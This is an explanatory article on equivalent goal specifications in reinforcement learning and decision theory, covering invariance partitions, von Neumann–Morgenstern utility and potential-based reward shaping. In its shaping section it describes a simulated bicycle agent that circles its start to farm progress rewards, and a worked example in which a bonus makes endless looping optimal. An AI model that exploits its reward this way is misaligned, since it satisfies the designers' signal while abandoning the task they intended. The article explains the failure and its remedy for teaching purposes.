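# When different goal specifications produce the same behaviour

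## What it means for two goals to be the same

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, a goal is whatever an agent's choices aim at, such as checkmate, a parcel on the right doorstep, or a room at 20 degrees. Anyone who builds or reasons about an agent has to write its goal down, and different fields do this differently. Classical planning uses a logical condition that is true in some states of the world and false in others. Economists use a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the goal is a reward function, which gives a number at every step. Goals can also be represented as automata, computer programs, or neural networks trained on human judgements.

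Two goals that are written very differently can lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change which option is best. Designers can therefore replace an awkward goal with one that is easier to use, but it is also harder to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, since several candidates will fit whatever the agent does. "The same behaviour" can mean the same first choice, the same ranking of all the options, or the same pattern of mistakes, and goals that agree on the first choice can differ on the other two.

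### Form and meaning

Linguists distinguish the syntax of a sentence (how its words fit together) from its semantics (what it means). Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, apply this distinction to goals. Their example from English is "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex", which differ in grammar but have the same meaning. In their view, a reward function is also a piece of syntax. A reward of 7 has meaning only once there is a rule for adding up rewards over time and across possible outcomes, and the totals rank some ways of acting above others. Two reward functions mean the same thing when they produce the same ranking.

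Abel and Ho give the example of eating out less and cooking at home more. They call these goals semantically similar, but add that the choice between them may still matter, because it is easier to start planning from a single dish than from all the places one could avoid. The goals are similar rather than the same because whether they agree depends on what the household can do. If it eats seven dinners a week, each either at home or in a restaurant, then one fewer restaurant dinner means one more home dinner, and any week that does better by one goal does better by the other. If the household can also skip dinner, it can replace two restaurant meals with two skipped dinners, which is progress towards eating out less but not towards cooking more.

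The analogy makes the meaning of a goal seem more settled than it is. For most of their paper, Abel and Ho take it to be a preference ordering over policies, which ranks every possible way of acting from best to worst (an ordinary reward function can't express some of these rankings). But when they discuss potential shaping, a method of adding reward for progress without changing which course of action is best, they define meaning as "the optimal behavior". That is a much weaker standard, because two goals can agree on the best behavior and rank everything below it differently.

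Another reason not to equate a goal with the behaviour it produces is that goals and behaviour combine differently. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one, so it takes a route past the blue one. In another situation, the rat wants the big cheese and a small pink one, so it goes past the pink one. Averaging the two routes may lead the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat instead combines the goals before planning a route, it collects all three cheeses.

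*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) explained goals through preferences before reinforcement learning had its current vocabulary. It began with the planning programs of its day, which treated a goal as a yes-or-no condition. On the simplest reading, there are two outcomes, goal achieved and goal not achieved, and any utility function that assigns a higher number to the first represents the goal. Utilities of 1 and 0 represent it as well as 100 and −3 do. All such functions represent the same goal, so sameness is easy to establish on this reading, but uninteresting.

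Wellman and Doyle thought this reading too crude. They gave the counterexample of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way, so many are worse than many outcomes without bananas. They proposed instead that a condition is a goal when satisfying it is at least as good as not satisfying it, all else being equal. A goal in this sense determines only part of an agent's preferences. Two couriers may both have the goals that the parcel arrives tonight and that the van stays undamaged, but on an icy evening one drives and the other waits. Agents with identical goal statements can therefore have different preferences, and predicting how an agent will choose between competing goals requires knowing how strongly it cares about each.

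On their account, whether something counts as a goal can also depend on how one describes the outcomes. People like wearing a raincoat when they are out in the rain and dislike it otherwise. If "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" are separate features of an outcome, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal, because the preference depends on the weather. If the same outcomes are described by features that let the coat vary, all else equal, only when it is raining, then wearing it is a goal.

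### Environments, policies and returns

Comparing goals exactly requires a formal setting, usually a Markov decision process, which models an agent acting step by step in a partly random world. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions for a world with finitely many states and actions.

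An environment is that world with the goal left out:

(S, A, μ₀, τ)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, μ₀ the distribution from which the starting state comes, and τ(s' | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. A policy is a rule for behaving in the environment. It gives, for every state, the probability of each action:

π(a | s)

A reward function adds the goal. It assigns a number to each transition, so it may depend on where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up:

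R(s, a, s')

The return of a trajectory, meaning one complete run through the environment, is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 received two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the same policy can produce many different trajectories. The value of a state under a policy is the average return over those trajectories when the agent starts there:

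V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s, actions from π]

Averaging this over the possible starting states gives a single score J(π) for the policy. The policy order is the ranking of all policies by this score.

An optimal policy is one with the highest score:

J(π) ≥ J(π') for every policy π'

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a slightly stricter definition of "optimal". Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. A policy is optimal in this sense if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest Q. The difference shows up in states that a policy never visits. A courier who always drives to the right town, but would do something foolish in a town he never enters, still has the highest score but is not optimal by the stricter definition. Anyone who calls two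 goals equivalent because they have the same optimal policies should say which definition they mean.

### Sameness relative to an observable

These definitions offer several candidates for the thing that equivalent goals are supposed to share: the optimal policies, the policy order, the returns. Skalse and colleagues do not pick a winner. They let f stand for anything one can compute from a reward function, and call two reward functions equivalent for f when the result is the same for both:

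R₁ and R₂ are the same for f if and only if f(R₁) = f(R₂)

We can call f an observable. Each choice of f places every reward function in exactly one group, called an equivalence class. Skalse and colleagues call the full set of these classes the invariance partition of f.

The motivation comes from reward learning, where a program infers a reward function from data such as an expert's demonstrations or a person's comparisons between two runs. If f describes the data, two reward functions in the same group produce exactly the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. f can also describe what somebody wants to do with the learned reward function, such as computing an optimal policy. In that case, confusing two members of the same group does no harm. The ambiguity of the data and the tolerance of the application are the same kind of mathematical object, so one can be checked against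 the other.

Most observables depend on settings. For example, a policy is optimal for a particular environment and discount factor, so goals that count as the same under one setting may count as different under another.

### A courier at a junction

A small example shows how the main notions differ. A courier stands at a junction with three roads, to the towns X, Y and Z. He takes one road and collects the reward for that town, and the episode ends. Only one step is rewarded, so discounting has no effect and the Q of each road is the reward at the end of it. We compare five goals for the courier.

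| Goal | Reward at X, Y, Z | Best road | Order of the towns | Y for sure, or half X and half Z? | Boltzmann choices of X, Y, Z (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 0 | X | X, Y, Z | Y (2 against 1.5) | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
| B | 6, 4, 0 | X | X, Y, Z | Y (4 against 3) | 87.9%, 11.9%, 0.2% |
| C | 3, 1, 0 | X | X, Y, Z | the gamble (1.5 against 1) | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% |
| D | 3, 0, 2 | X | X, Z, Y | the gamble (2.5 against 0) | 70.5%, 3.5%, 25.9% |
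| E | 8, 7, 5 | X | X, Y, Z | Y (7 against 6.5) | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |

An optimal courier drives to X whichever of the five goals he has. If the observable is the optimal policy, all five goals are the same, and a dispatcher who sees only where the van goes can never tell which goal he has.

If two goals count as the same only when they rank the three towns in the same order, D differs from the other four goals because it ranks Z above Y. This difference matters when the courier might not learn the best policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical learning algorithms are often not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so it may be wise to preserve the entire policy order. If the courier does not learn to take the best road, the choice between D and A still matters because they rank different towns second.

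Goals A and C rank the towns in the same order but lead to different choices over some gambles. Suppose the courier can either drive to Y or let a fair coin send him to X or Z. With goal A, the coin toss is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 on average and Y is worth 2, so he drives to Y. With goal C, the coin toss is still worth 1.5 but Y is worth 1, so he tosses the coin. The order X, Y, Z doesn't determine which option he should choose. *Values*, a reference page on the theory of agents, makes the general point with an agent that can go left, where nothing changes, or right, where the result may be good or bad. If the agent has only an ordering of these outcomes, it can't judge whether the chance of the good one is worth the risk of the bad one.

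At any given odds, the courier's choice between Y and a gamble on X or Z depends on where Y's value falls between Z's and X's. Under goal A, the courier is indifferent when the chance of X is 2/3, because 3 × 2/3 = 2. That chance is also 2/3 under goal B (6 × 2/3 = 4) and goal E (8 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 7), but it is 1/3 under goal C. A, B and E therefore agree about every gamble over the three towns.

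In this environment, a policy that picks roads at random is a gamble over towns, so A, B and E also share the same policy order. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that if two utility functions rank all policies alike, mixtures included, then one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Goal B is A times 2, and goal E is A plus 5. Goal C can't be produced from A in this way. Keeping Z at 0 requires a constant of 0, and keeping X at 3 then requires a multiplier of 1, which leaves Y at 2 when goal C requires 1.

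So far the courier has made no mistakes. People do, and a common model of someone who errs, but errs less often when more is at stake, is the Boltzmann-rational agent. It takes every action some of the time, with probabilities

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), the sum running over all actions b

The number β says how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β close to 0 it chooses almost at random, and as β grows it comes closer and closer to always taking the best. (Usage is untidy here. Skalse and colleagues call β the inverse temperature, and Skalse and Abate call it the temperature.)

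When β = 1, the three exponentials for goal A are e³ ≈ 20.09, e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each by their sum, 28.47, gives roughly 70, 26 and 4 per cent. For goal B the exponentials are e⁶ ≈ 403.4, e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and 1, and the shares are about 88, 12 and 0 per cent. The courier with goal B makes fewer mistakes than the courier with goal A, although they agree about every gamble. Goal E multiplies each of A's exponentials, and therefore their sum, by e⁵. The factor cancels, so the percentages are the same as for goal A.

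A Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour depends on the absolute size of the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves these differences unchanged, while doubling every reward doubles them. However, a courier with goal B and β = ½ behaves exactly like one with goal A and β = 1, so an observer must know β beforehand to tell the two goals apart by counting trips.

Goal E is harmless partly because the roads are laid out so that every trip has one paid step and collects the extra 5 once. If the road to Z had two paid steps and each added the extra 5, a courier with goal E would have a new reason to go to Z.

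### Finer and coarser notions

In the courier's case, the notions can be ordered from strictest to loosest, with each one merging groups from the one before and splitting none. If two goals are the same only when their reward numbers are equal, all five goals are different. If they need only produce the same Boltzmann choices at β = 1, A and E are the same, while B, C and D remain separate. Requiring only the same preferences over gambles adds B to the group with A and E, requiring only the same order of the towns adds C, and requiring only the same best road adds D, which puts all five goals in one group.

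Skalse and colleagues define this relation in general. An observable f is no more ambiguous than g, written f ≤ g, when any two reward functions that give the same value of f also give the same value of g. Each group of reward functions that share a value of f then fits inside a group that share a value of g, so f is the finer notion of sameness. The finest observable is the reward function itself, for which every goal is equivalent only to itself, and the coarsest is one that has the same value for every reward function.

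If g can be computed from f, then f ≤ g, because two goals that give the same f must also give the same g. In the courier example with β = 1, the percentages for goal A show that X is worth 1 more than Y, since ln(70.5/25.9) is about 1, and 3 more than Z, since ln(70.5/3.5) is about 3. These differences determine the preferences over gambles, which determine the order of the towns, which determines the best road, but none of these three steps can be reversed.

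If f describes the data and g the use, the data therefore suffice for the use exactly when f ≤ g. A dispatcher who knows only that the best road is X can send another optimal courier to the same place. She cannot predict whether the first courier would accept the coin toss, because goals A and C both fit what she has seen but imply opposite choices. A dispatcher with a long record of a Boltzmann-rational courier's trips can predict this if she knows β. The erratic courier reveals more than the flawless one because he makes worse errors less often, so the frequency of his errors indicates the size of the differences between his options. Skalse and colleagues find the same effect in comparisons between trajectories, where Boltzmann noise reveals magnitudes, while noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments reveal only an order. The result requires infinite data and noise of exactly that form,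 and many other kinds of noise would not reveal the magnitudes.

Some notions of sameness cannot be ranked from fine to coarse, because each separates goals that the other treats as the same. Suppose the road to Y now forks, with an even chance of ending in Y-north or Y-south. Goal A gives a reward of 2 in either place. A new goal F matches A at X and Z, with rewards of 3 and 0, but gives 4 in Y-north and 0 in Y-south. The road to Y is worth 2 on average under both goals, so a Boltzmann-rational courier chooses among the three roads with the same frequencies under each. But when he compares a finished trip to X with one to Y-north, he prefers the trip to X under A and the trip to Y-north under F. Comparisons of trips, including gambles over trips, therefore separate A from F, while Boltzmann choices do not. The reverse is true of A and B, which Boltzmann choices separate but comparisons of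 trips or gambles never do.

The change from A to F is an example of what Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average fixed. Whether A and F match depends on the odds at the fork. If three trips in four ended in Y-north, the road to Y would be worth 3 under goal F but still 2 under goal A. Skalse and Abate therefore warn that replacing a reward function with its average over next states gives an equivalent goal only for one set of transition probabilities.

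Skalse and colleagues prove that data from two incomparable observables together leave strictly less ambiguity about a goal than data from either one alone. The courier's trip frequencies rule out B, and his comparison of Y-north with X rules out F. Skalse and colleagues add that this gain may be hard to get within one fixed environment, because most of the usual data sources leave similar ambiguities.

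All these notions are all-or-nothing. A goal with rewards (3, 1.99, 0) falls outside A's group for gambles, although the chance of X at which the courier becomes indifferent moves only from 0.667 to 0.663. Skalse and Abate caution against using the ordinary straight-line distance between rewards to measure how much goals differ, since reward functions that are close together can differ greatly in what they favour, and ones that are far apart can differ little. For example, C is at distance 1 from A but disagrees with it on some gambles, while B and E, at distances of about 3.6 and 8.7, agree with A on every gamble.

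## Two utility functions over the same gambles

The courier's goals A, B and E agree about every gamble because each is a stretched or shifted copy of the others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, proved in the 1940s that two utility functions agree about every gamble only if they are related in this way. Their setting has outcomes, gambles that give each outcome with a stated probability, and an agent that compares gambles. It is simpler than a Markov decision process because it has no steps and no rewards along the way.

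The theorem applies to any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms, which textbooks now usually give in this form:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a given chance of L, with N otherwise, to the same chance of M, with N otherwise.

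Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't include a separate independence axiom. They give equally good options the same utility, so either can replace the other inside a gamble. They also assume that a gamble whose prizes are further gambles is worth the same as a single gamble with the odds multiplied out. Someone who enjoys suspense might disagree, and von Neumann and Morgenstern concede that their theory can't account for pleasure in gambling itself. They also have doubts about completeness, since people can't always say which of two things they prefer. They take the probabilities as known, so a change in the agent's beliefs can't be offset by a change in its utilities.

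### Calibrating each outcome

The proof uses the best outcome, B, and the worst outcome, W, as reference points. By continuity, for each outcome x there is a probability p(x) at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and getting B with probability p(x) and W otherwise. This probability is unique because the agent always prefers a higher chance of B. For the reference points themselves, p(B) = 1 and p(W) = 0.

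Now take a gamble that gives outcome x₁ with probability q₁, x₂ with probability q₂, and so on. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if we replace each outcome with its own gamble between B and W. Once we multiply out the odds, all that remains is a single chance of B:

q₁ p(x₁) + q₂ p(x₂) + …

The agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance of B. This chance is the average of p over the gamble's outcomes, so p is a utility function for the agent.

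Suppose u is another utility function whose averages rank all gambles in the same order. The agent is indifferent between x and the gamble that calibrates it, so u must give them the same score:

u(x) = p(x) u(B) + (1 − p(x)) u(W) = u(W) + [u(B) − u(W)] p(x)

So u is p multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The same holds for any other function that ranks the gambles this way, so they are all rescaled copies of one another. Conversely, multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to every average, so the ranking of gambles doesn't change.

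### The same order without the same gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern give the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Suppose her utilities are 0 for milk, 1.2 for coffee and 2 for tea. Squaring them gives 0, 1.44 and 4, which keeps the drinks in the same order but changes some choices among gambles, as with the courier's goals A and C. If she can have either coffee or a fair coin toss between tea and milk, she chooses the coffee under the first function (1.2 against 1) and the coin toss under the second (2 against 1.44). The two functions lead to different choices whenever the chance of tea is between 36 per cent (1.44/4) and 60 per cent (1.2/2).

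Economists call two utility functions ordinally equivalent when they rank sure outcomes the same way, and cardinally equivalent when they also rank gambles the same way. Applying any increasing function, such as a logarithm, to a utility function preserves ordinal equivalence, but only multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant preserves cardinal equivalence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare this to the history of temperature. When people could tell only that one body was warmer than another, any numbers in the right order would do, but with the gas thermometer they could choose only the zero and the size of a degree.

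If she takes the coffee, von Neumann and Morgenstern read this as a sign that the step from milk to coffee matters more to her than the step from coffee to tea (1.2 against 0.8). She might also take it because she dislikes risk. We can't tell from the numbers which explanation is right, since they come only from her choices among gambles. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what she will choose, but it matters when we compare her utilities with somebody else's.

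### Equivalent goals with different sums

Goals rarely come one at a time. The usual way to combine two utility functions is to add them, and one would hope that replacing either with an equivalent one makes no difference. An equivalence with this property is a congruence. Writing ~ for "is equivalent to", it requires that

u ~ u' and v ~ v' together imply u + v ~ u' + v'

Having the same last digit is a congruence for adding whole numbers, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. Having the same number of digits is not a congruence, because 40 and 60 both have two digits, but 50 + 40 has two digits and 50 + 60 has three.

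Cardinal equivalence isn't a congruence either. Suppose goal P values two options at 3 and 0, and goal Q values them at 0 and 2.

| | First option | Second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | first |
| Q | 0 | 2 | second |
| P + Q | 3 | 2 | first |
| 2Q | 0 | 4 | second |
| P + 2Q | 3 | 4 | second |

An agent with goal 2Q makes the same choices as an agent with goal Q, over these options and all gambles between them. But an agent with goal P + 2Q chooses differently from an agent with goal P + Q. The choice switches when Q is multiplied by 1.5. Adding a constant to Q doesn't affect the choice, because adding 10 to both of Q's values adds 10 to both sums.

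Some options can't have the highest sum at any scale. Suppose a third option scores 2 on P and 1.5 on Q. If we multiply Q by k, the first option has the highest sum when k is below 2/3, the third when k is between 2/3 and 4, and the second when k is above 4. A fourth option that scores 1 on both P and Q never has the highest sum, since the third beats it on both goals. The separate preferences therefore narrow the choice to three options, and the relative scale determines which of them has the highest sum.

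This is awkward for Abel and Ho, who take a goal's meaning to be its preference order but also hold that goals are compositional. A runner, for example, can combine finishing a marathon with avoiding injury. In linguistics, a meaning is compositional if it follows from the meanings of the parts and how they are combined. If the parts are preference orders and the rule is addition, the meaning of P + Q doesn't follow from the meanings of P and Q. Giving each goal a fixed unit would preserve addition, but Q and 2Q would then have different meanings even though each leads to the same choices on its own.

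A designer who writes down two objectives therefore also needs to specify the exchange rate between them to define a joint goal. Testing an agent on each objective separately will not reveal that rate.

The same difficulty arises for someone who is unsure which goal is right and wants to weight each by its probability. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example from ethics. In average utilitarianism, a world's value is the average wellbeing of its people, and in total utilitarianism it is the sum. If we set the two scales to agree about worlds with one person, then the total view determines almost every choice in a world of billions, even for someone who thinks the average view is much more likely. The average view dominates instead if we set the scales to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

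### Comparing one agent's utility with another's

If P and Q belong to two people, choosing k means deciding how much a gain for one counts against a loss for the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern warn that their theorem implies nothing about such comparisons. Jeremy Bentham had the same worry much earlier, and in a passage that opens Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009), he likens adding up different people's happiness to adding 20 apples to 20 pears.

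List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, makes the problem precise by asking which comparisons stay the same under which changes of scale. A comparison is meaningful only if every equivalent set of numbers gives the same result.

| Changes that count as making no difference | "Ann is better off than Ben" | "Ann gains twice what Ben loses" |
|---|---|---|
| A separate increasing function for each person | no meaning | no meaning |
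| A separate multiple and constant for each person | no meaning | no meaning |
| One shared multiple, separate constants | no meaning | meaning |
| One shared multiple and one shared constant | meaning | meaning |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes only the equivalence in the second row. Ranking options by the sum of utilities requires the equivalence in the third row, which applies to the two goals as a pair, so we may double P only if we also double Q.

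The economist Kenneth Arrow showed a limit on combining preferences without a common scale. If all we have is each person's ranking of three or more options, no rule always produces a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, avoiding a dictator and deciding between any two options solely from people's preferences about those two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen took this to mean that social choice needs richer information than rankings. Cardinal utilities with separate scales aren't rich enough. If a rule may look at only two options at a time, we can rescale anyone's utilities for those options to 1 and 0 without changing what they mean, which leaves only the information about which option the person prefers.

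Multiplying utilities avoids the problem. John Nash's bargaining rule takes each person's gain over a fallback, the outcome if they fail to agree, and picks the option with the largest product of gains. If the fallback is worth 0 to both P and Q, the first three options score 0, 0 and 3. Doubling Q doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same. But the rule needs a fallback, and its ranking breaks the independence axiom, so the pair no longer behaves like a single agent with a utility function. For example, a coin toss between the first two options is worth 1.5 to P and 1 to Q on average, so it scores 1.5, although each option scores 0 by itself.

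### Proposals for a common scale

The simplest proposal, the zero-one rule, gives each person's worst outcome the value 0 and the best the value 1. P and Q then tie over the first two options, which seems fair. Now add an option that P values at 1 and Q at −8. Q's values now run from −8 to 2, so Q's gap of 2 between the first two options is only a fifth of Q's range, while P's gap of 3 is still all of P's range. The first option now wins, although neither person would choose the option that was added. The rule doesn't apply if a person's utilities have no upper or lower limit. List reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts the rule for utility as preference satisfaction, but denies that utilitarian welfare economics needs utility in this sense.

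Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of best and worst is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance from the worst option to the average, or from the average to the best. *Statistical normalization methods* rejects both alternatives because a goal with a few terrible outcomes should carry as much weight as the same goal with the sign of every utility reversed, and under either alternative it doesn't.

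The paper's counterexample to the zero-one rule involves Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer. She gives 1 per cent credence to a theory that forbids all lies, and 99 per cent to a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The first theory puts nearly every act at the top or bottom of its scale, while her family's survival covers only a minute fraction of the second theory's scale. Under the zero-one rule, she should therefore not lie, even if her credence in the first theory falls to 0.000001 per cent.

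The paper proposes equalising the variance instead, which depends on how all the options spread around their average. Suppose one theory puts five options at 1 and five at 0, and another puts one at 1, one at 0 and eight at 0.5. Both have a range of 1, so the zero-one rule gives them equal weight. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22, so equalising the variance makes a difference under the second theory count about 2.2 times as much as a difference of the same size under the first.

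The paper's main argument starts from a theory that values all options equally and so has no influence on a decision. If we plot each theory as a point with one coordinate per option, its straight-line distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to its standard deviation, so theories at equal distances have equal variance. This result depends on the measure of distance, and using the largest difference on any coordinate gives the zero-one rule instead. A second argument, based on how much a little extra credence in a theory would improve decisions by that theory's standards, also supports variance, so the paper tentatively favours it.

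Variance has to be calculated over some set of options, and using only the available ones can produce a cycle. For example, three goals might rank options X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. When only two options are available, equalising variance gives every goal the same gap between them, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote. X then beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. The paper avoids this by averaging over all the choices a person might ever face, weighted by how likely she would have thought them before any experience. Nobody knows that distribution, and the paper concedes that its rule is hard to use. It also acknowledges a more basic objection, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and more may be at stake under some theories than others.

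Another possible unit, taken from psychology, is the smallest difference a person can notice. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* argues that such thresholds make utility functions almost unique and comparisons between people meaningful, though it doesn't claim they are the right basis for comparison. A person who notices a hundred steps between her worst and best outcomes would count ten times as much as one who notices ten. Measuring utility by how often people make mistakes, with the same β for everyone, has a similar flaw, because a careful chooser gets bigger numbers than a careless one with the same preferences.

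List accepts that no observation settles the scale but denies that this makes comparison impossible. He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's claim that several incompatible translations of a language can fit everything its speakers do. People still translate, because long-standing conventions determine which translation they use. Similarly, a society can agree that certain states of affairs count equally for everyone, or that some visible sign corresponds to a fixed amount of utility. Such an agreement fixes k for P and Q, but someone who rejects it doesn't make a mistake about what either person would choose.

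## A reward function with and without bonuses for progress

A utility function scores each outcome once, but an agent that collects rewards step by step can collect the same reward repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they taught a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The program first had to learn to balance, a stage Randløv (1998) describes in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The program sensed how far the bicycle leaned and how far the handlebars had turned, chose how hard to turn them and how far to shift its weight, and received a penalty when it fell. It fell about 500 times, on average, before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

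Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the result in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Part of every circle leads towards the goal, so the agent received a reward on each lap and no penalty for riding back.

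### The loop in numbers

The same thing can happen with three states in a row, s0, s1 and G. From s0 the agent can only move to s1. From s1 it can go back to s0 or on to G, where the episode ends. Reaching G gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Going straight from s0 to G is worth 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step.

Now add a bonus of 0.5 for each move from s0 to s1. Going straight to G is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. An agent that moves back and forth forever collects the bonus on every other step:

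0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / 0.19 ≈ 2.63

The best policy is now to loop forever without arriving. A smaller bonus would have been harmless, since looping gives a higher return only if the bonus is above about 0.21. That threshold depends on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 it is only about 0.02.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a remedy in 1999, in the paper that Klassen's slides present. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

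F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ(s1) = 0.5 and the other two potentials are 0. Arriving at s1 then earns 0.45, and leaving it costs 0.5.

| | Original reward | With the bonus | With potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from s0 to s1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Move from s1 to s0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Move from s1 to G | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total for going straight to G | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Total for looping forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

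Each lap now earns 0.45 and then −0.5 one step later, which is worth −0.45 after discounting. The agent still gets an early sign that s1 is a good state, but it can't gain reward by going there repeatedly.

### Why the extra reward cancels

The general proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run of T steps:

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − … + γᵀΦ(s_T) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs, so only the first and last remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

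If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. This result doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment.

Ng and his colleagues proved the theorem from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives

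Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q' is the value under the shaped reward. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a given β therefore makes the same mistakes equally often under both reward functions, and Skalse and colleagues prove that its behaviour can never distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it. Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour can, because a single move from s0 to s1 is worth 0 under the original reward and 0.45 under the shaped one.

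When episodes end, the potential of the final state can change which behaviour is best. Suppose we set Φ(G) to −2 in the chain and leave the other potentials as they were. Going straight to G is now worth 0.9 + 0.81 × (−2) = −0.72, while looping is still worth 0, so the agent stays away from the goal. The infinite version of the theorem avoids this by treating G as a state where the agent waits forever. Each step of waiting would then earn (0.9 − 1) × (−2) = 0.2, and these rewards would exactly make up for the loss. A program that stops at G never gives them, so the usual rule is to set the potential of every terminal state to 0. Without discounting, Ng and his colleagues also assume that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing more.

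A time limit can also end an episode in a non-terminal state, so that the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. This term is still 35 per cent of the last state's potential after 10 steps at γ = 0.9, and about 4 per cent after 324 steps at γ = 0.99.

### When no other bonus is safe

Ng and his colleagues also proved that potential shaping is the only bonus guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged when the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities or the original reward function. Any other bonus changes the optimal policies for some combination of environment and original reward.

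The core of the proof is short. Suppose a bonus F has the same discounted total along every infinite path from a given state. Call that total −Φ(s). The total from s is the bonus on the first move plus the discounted total from the next state:

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s')

Rearranging this gives F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so F is potential shaping. Any other bonus gives different totals on two paths that start in the same state. If the agent can choose between those two paths and the original reward is 0 everywhere, both paths are optimal without the bonus, but only one is optimal with it.

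In the chain, a bonus of 0.2 shows why the original reward has to be unknown. If G gives a reward of 1, going straight to G is worth 1.1 and looping is worth about 1.05, so the bonus is safe. If G gives 0.9, going straight is worth only 1.01, so the agent loops. A designer who knows that G gives 1 can therefore use a bonus that isn't potential shaping. So can a designer who knows the transition probabilities, because she can shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average reward. Potential shaping doesn't require knowing the original reward or the transition probabilities, but it does require using the agent's γ. If she computes the shaping with γ = 1 for an agent that discounts at 0.9, each lap gives the agent 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05.

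Designers usually know something about the environment, a case the original converse doesn't cover. In a grid world, for example, they may not know where the walls are but can be sure that the agent won't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential shaping is still the only safe bonus when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided the agent might have control over the rest. Specifically, if a state could lead to either of two next states, there must be two different actions, one that could lead to each. Some such condition is necessary, because no bonus can change the behaviour of an agent with only one action in every state.

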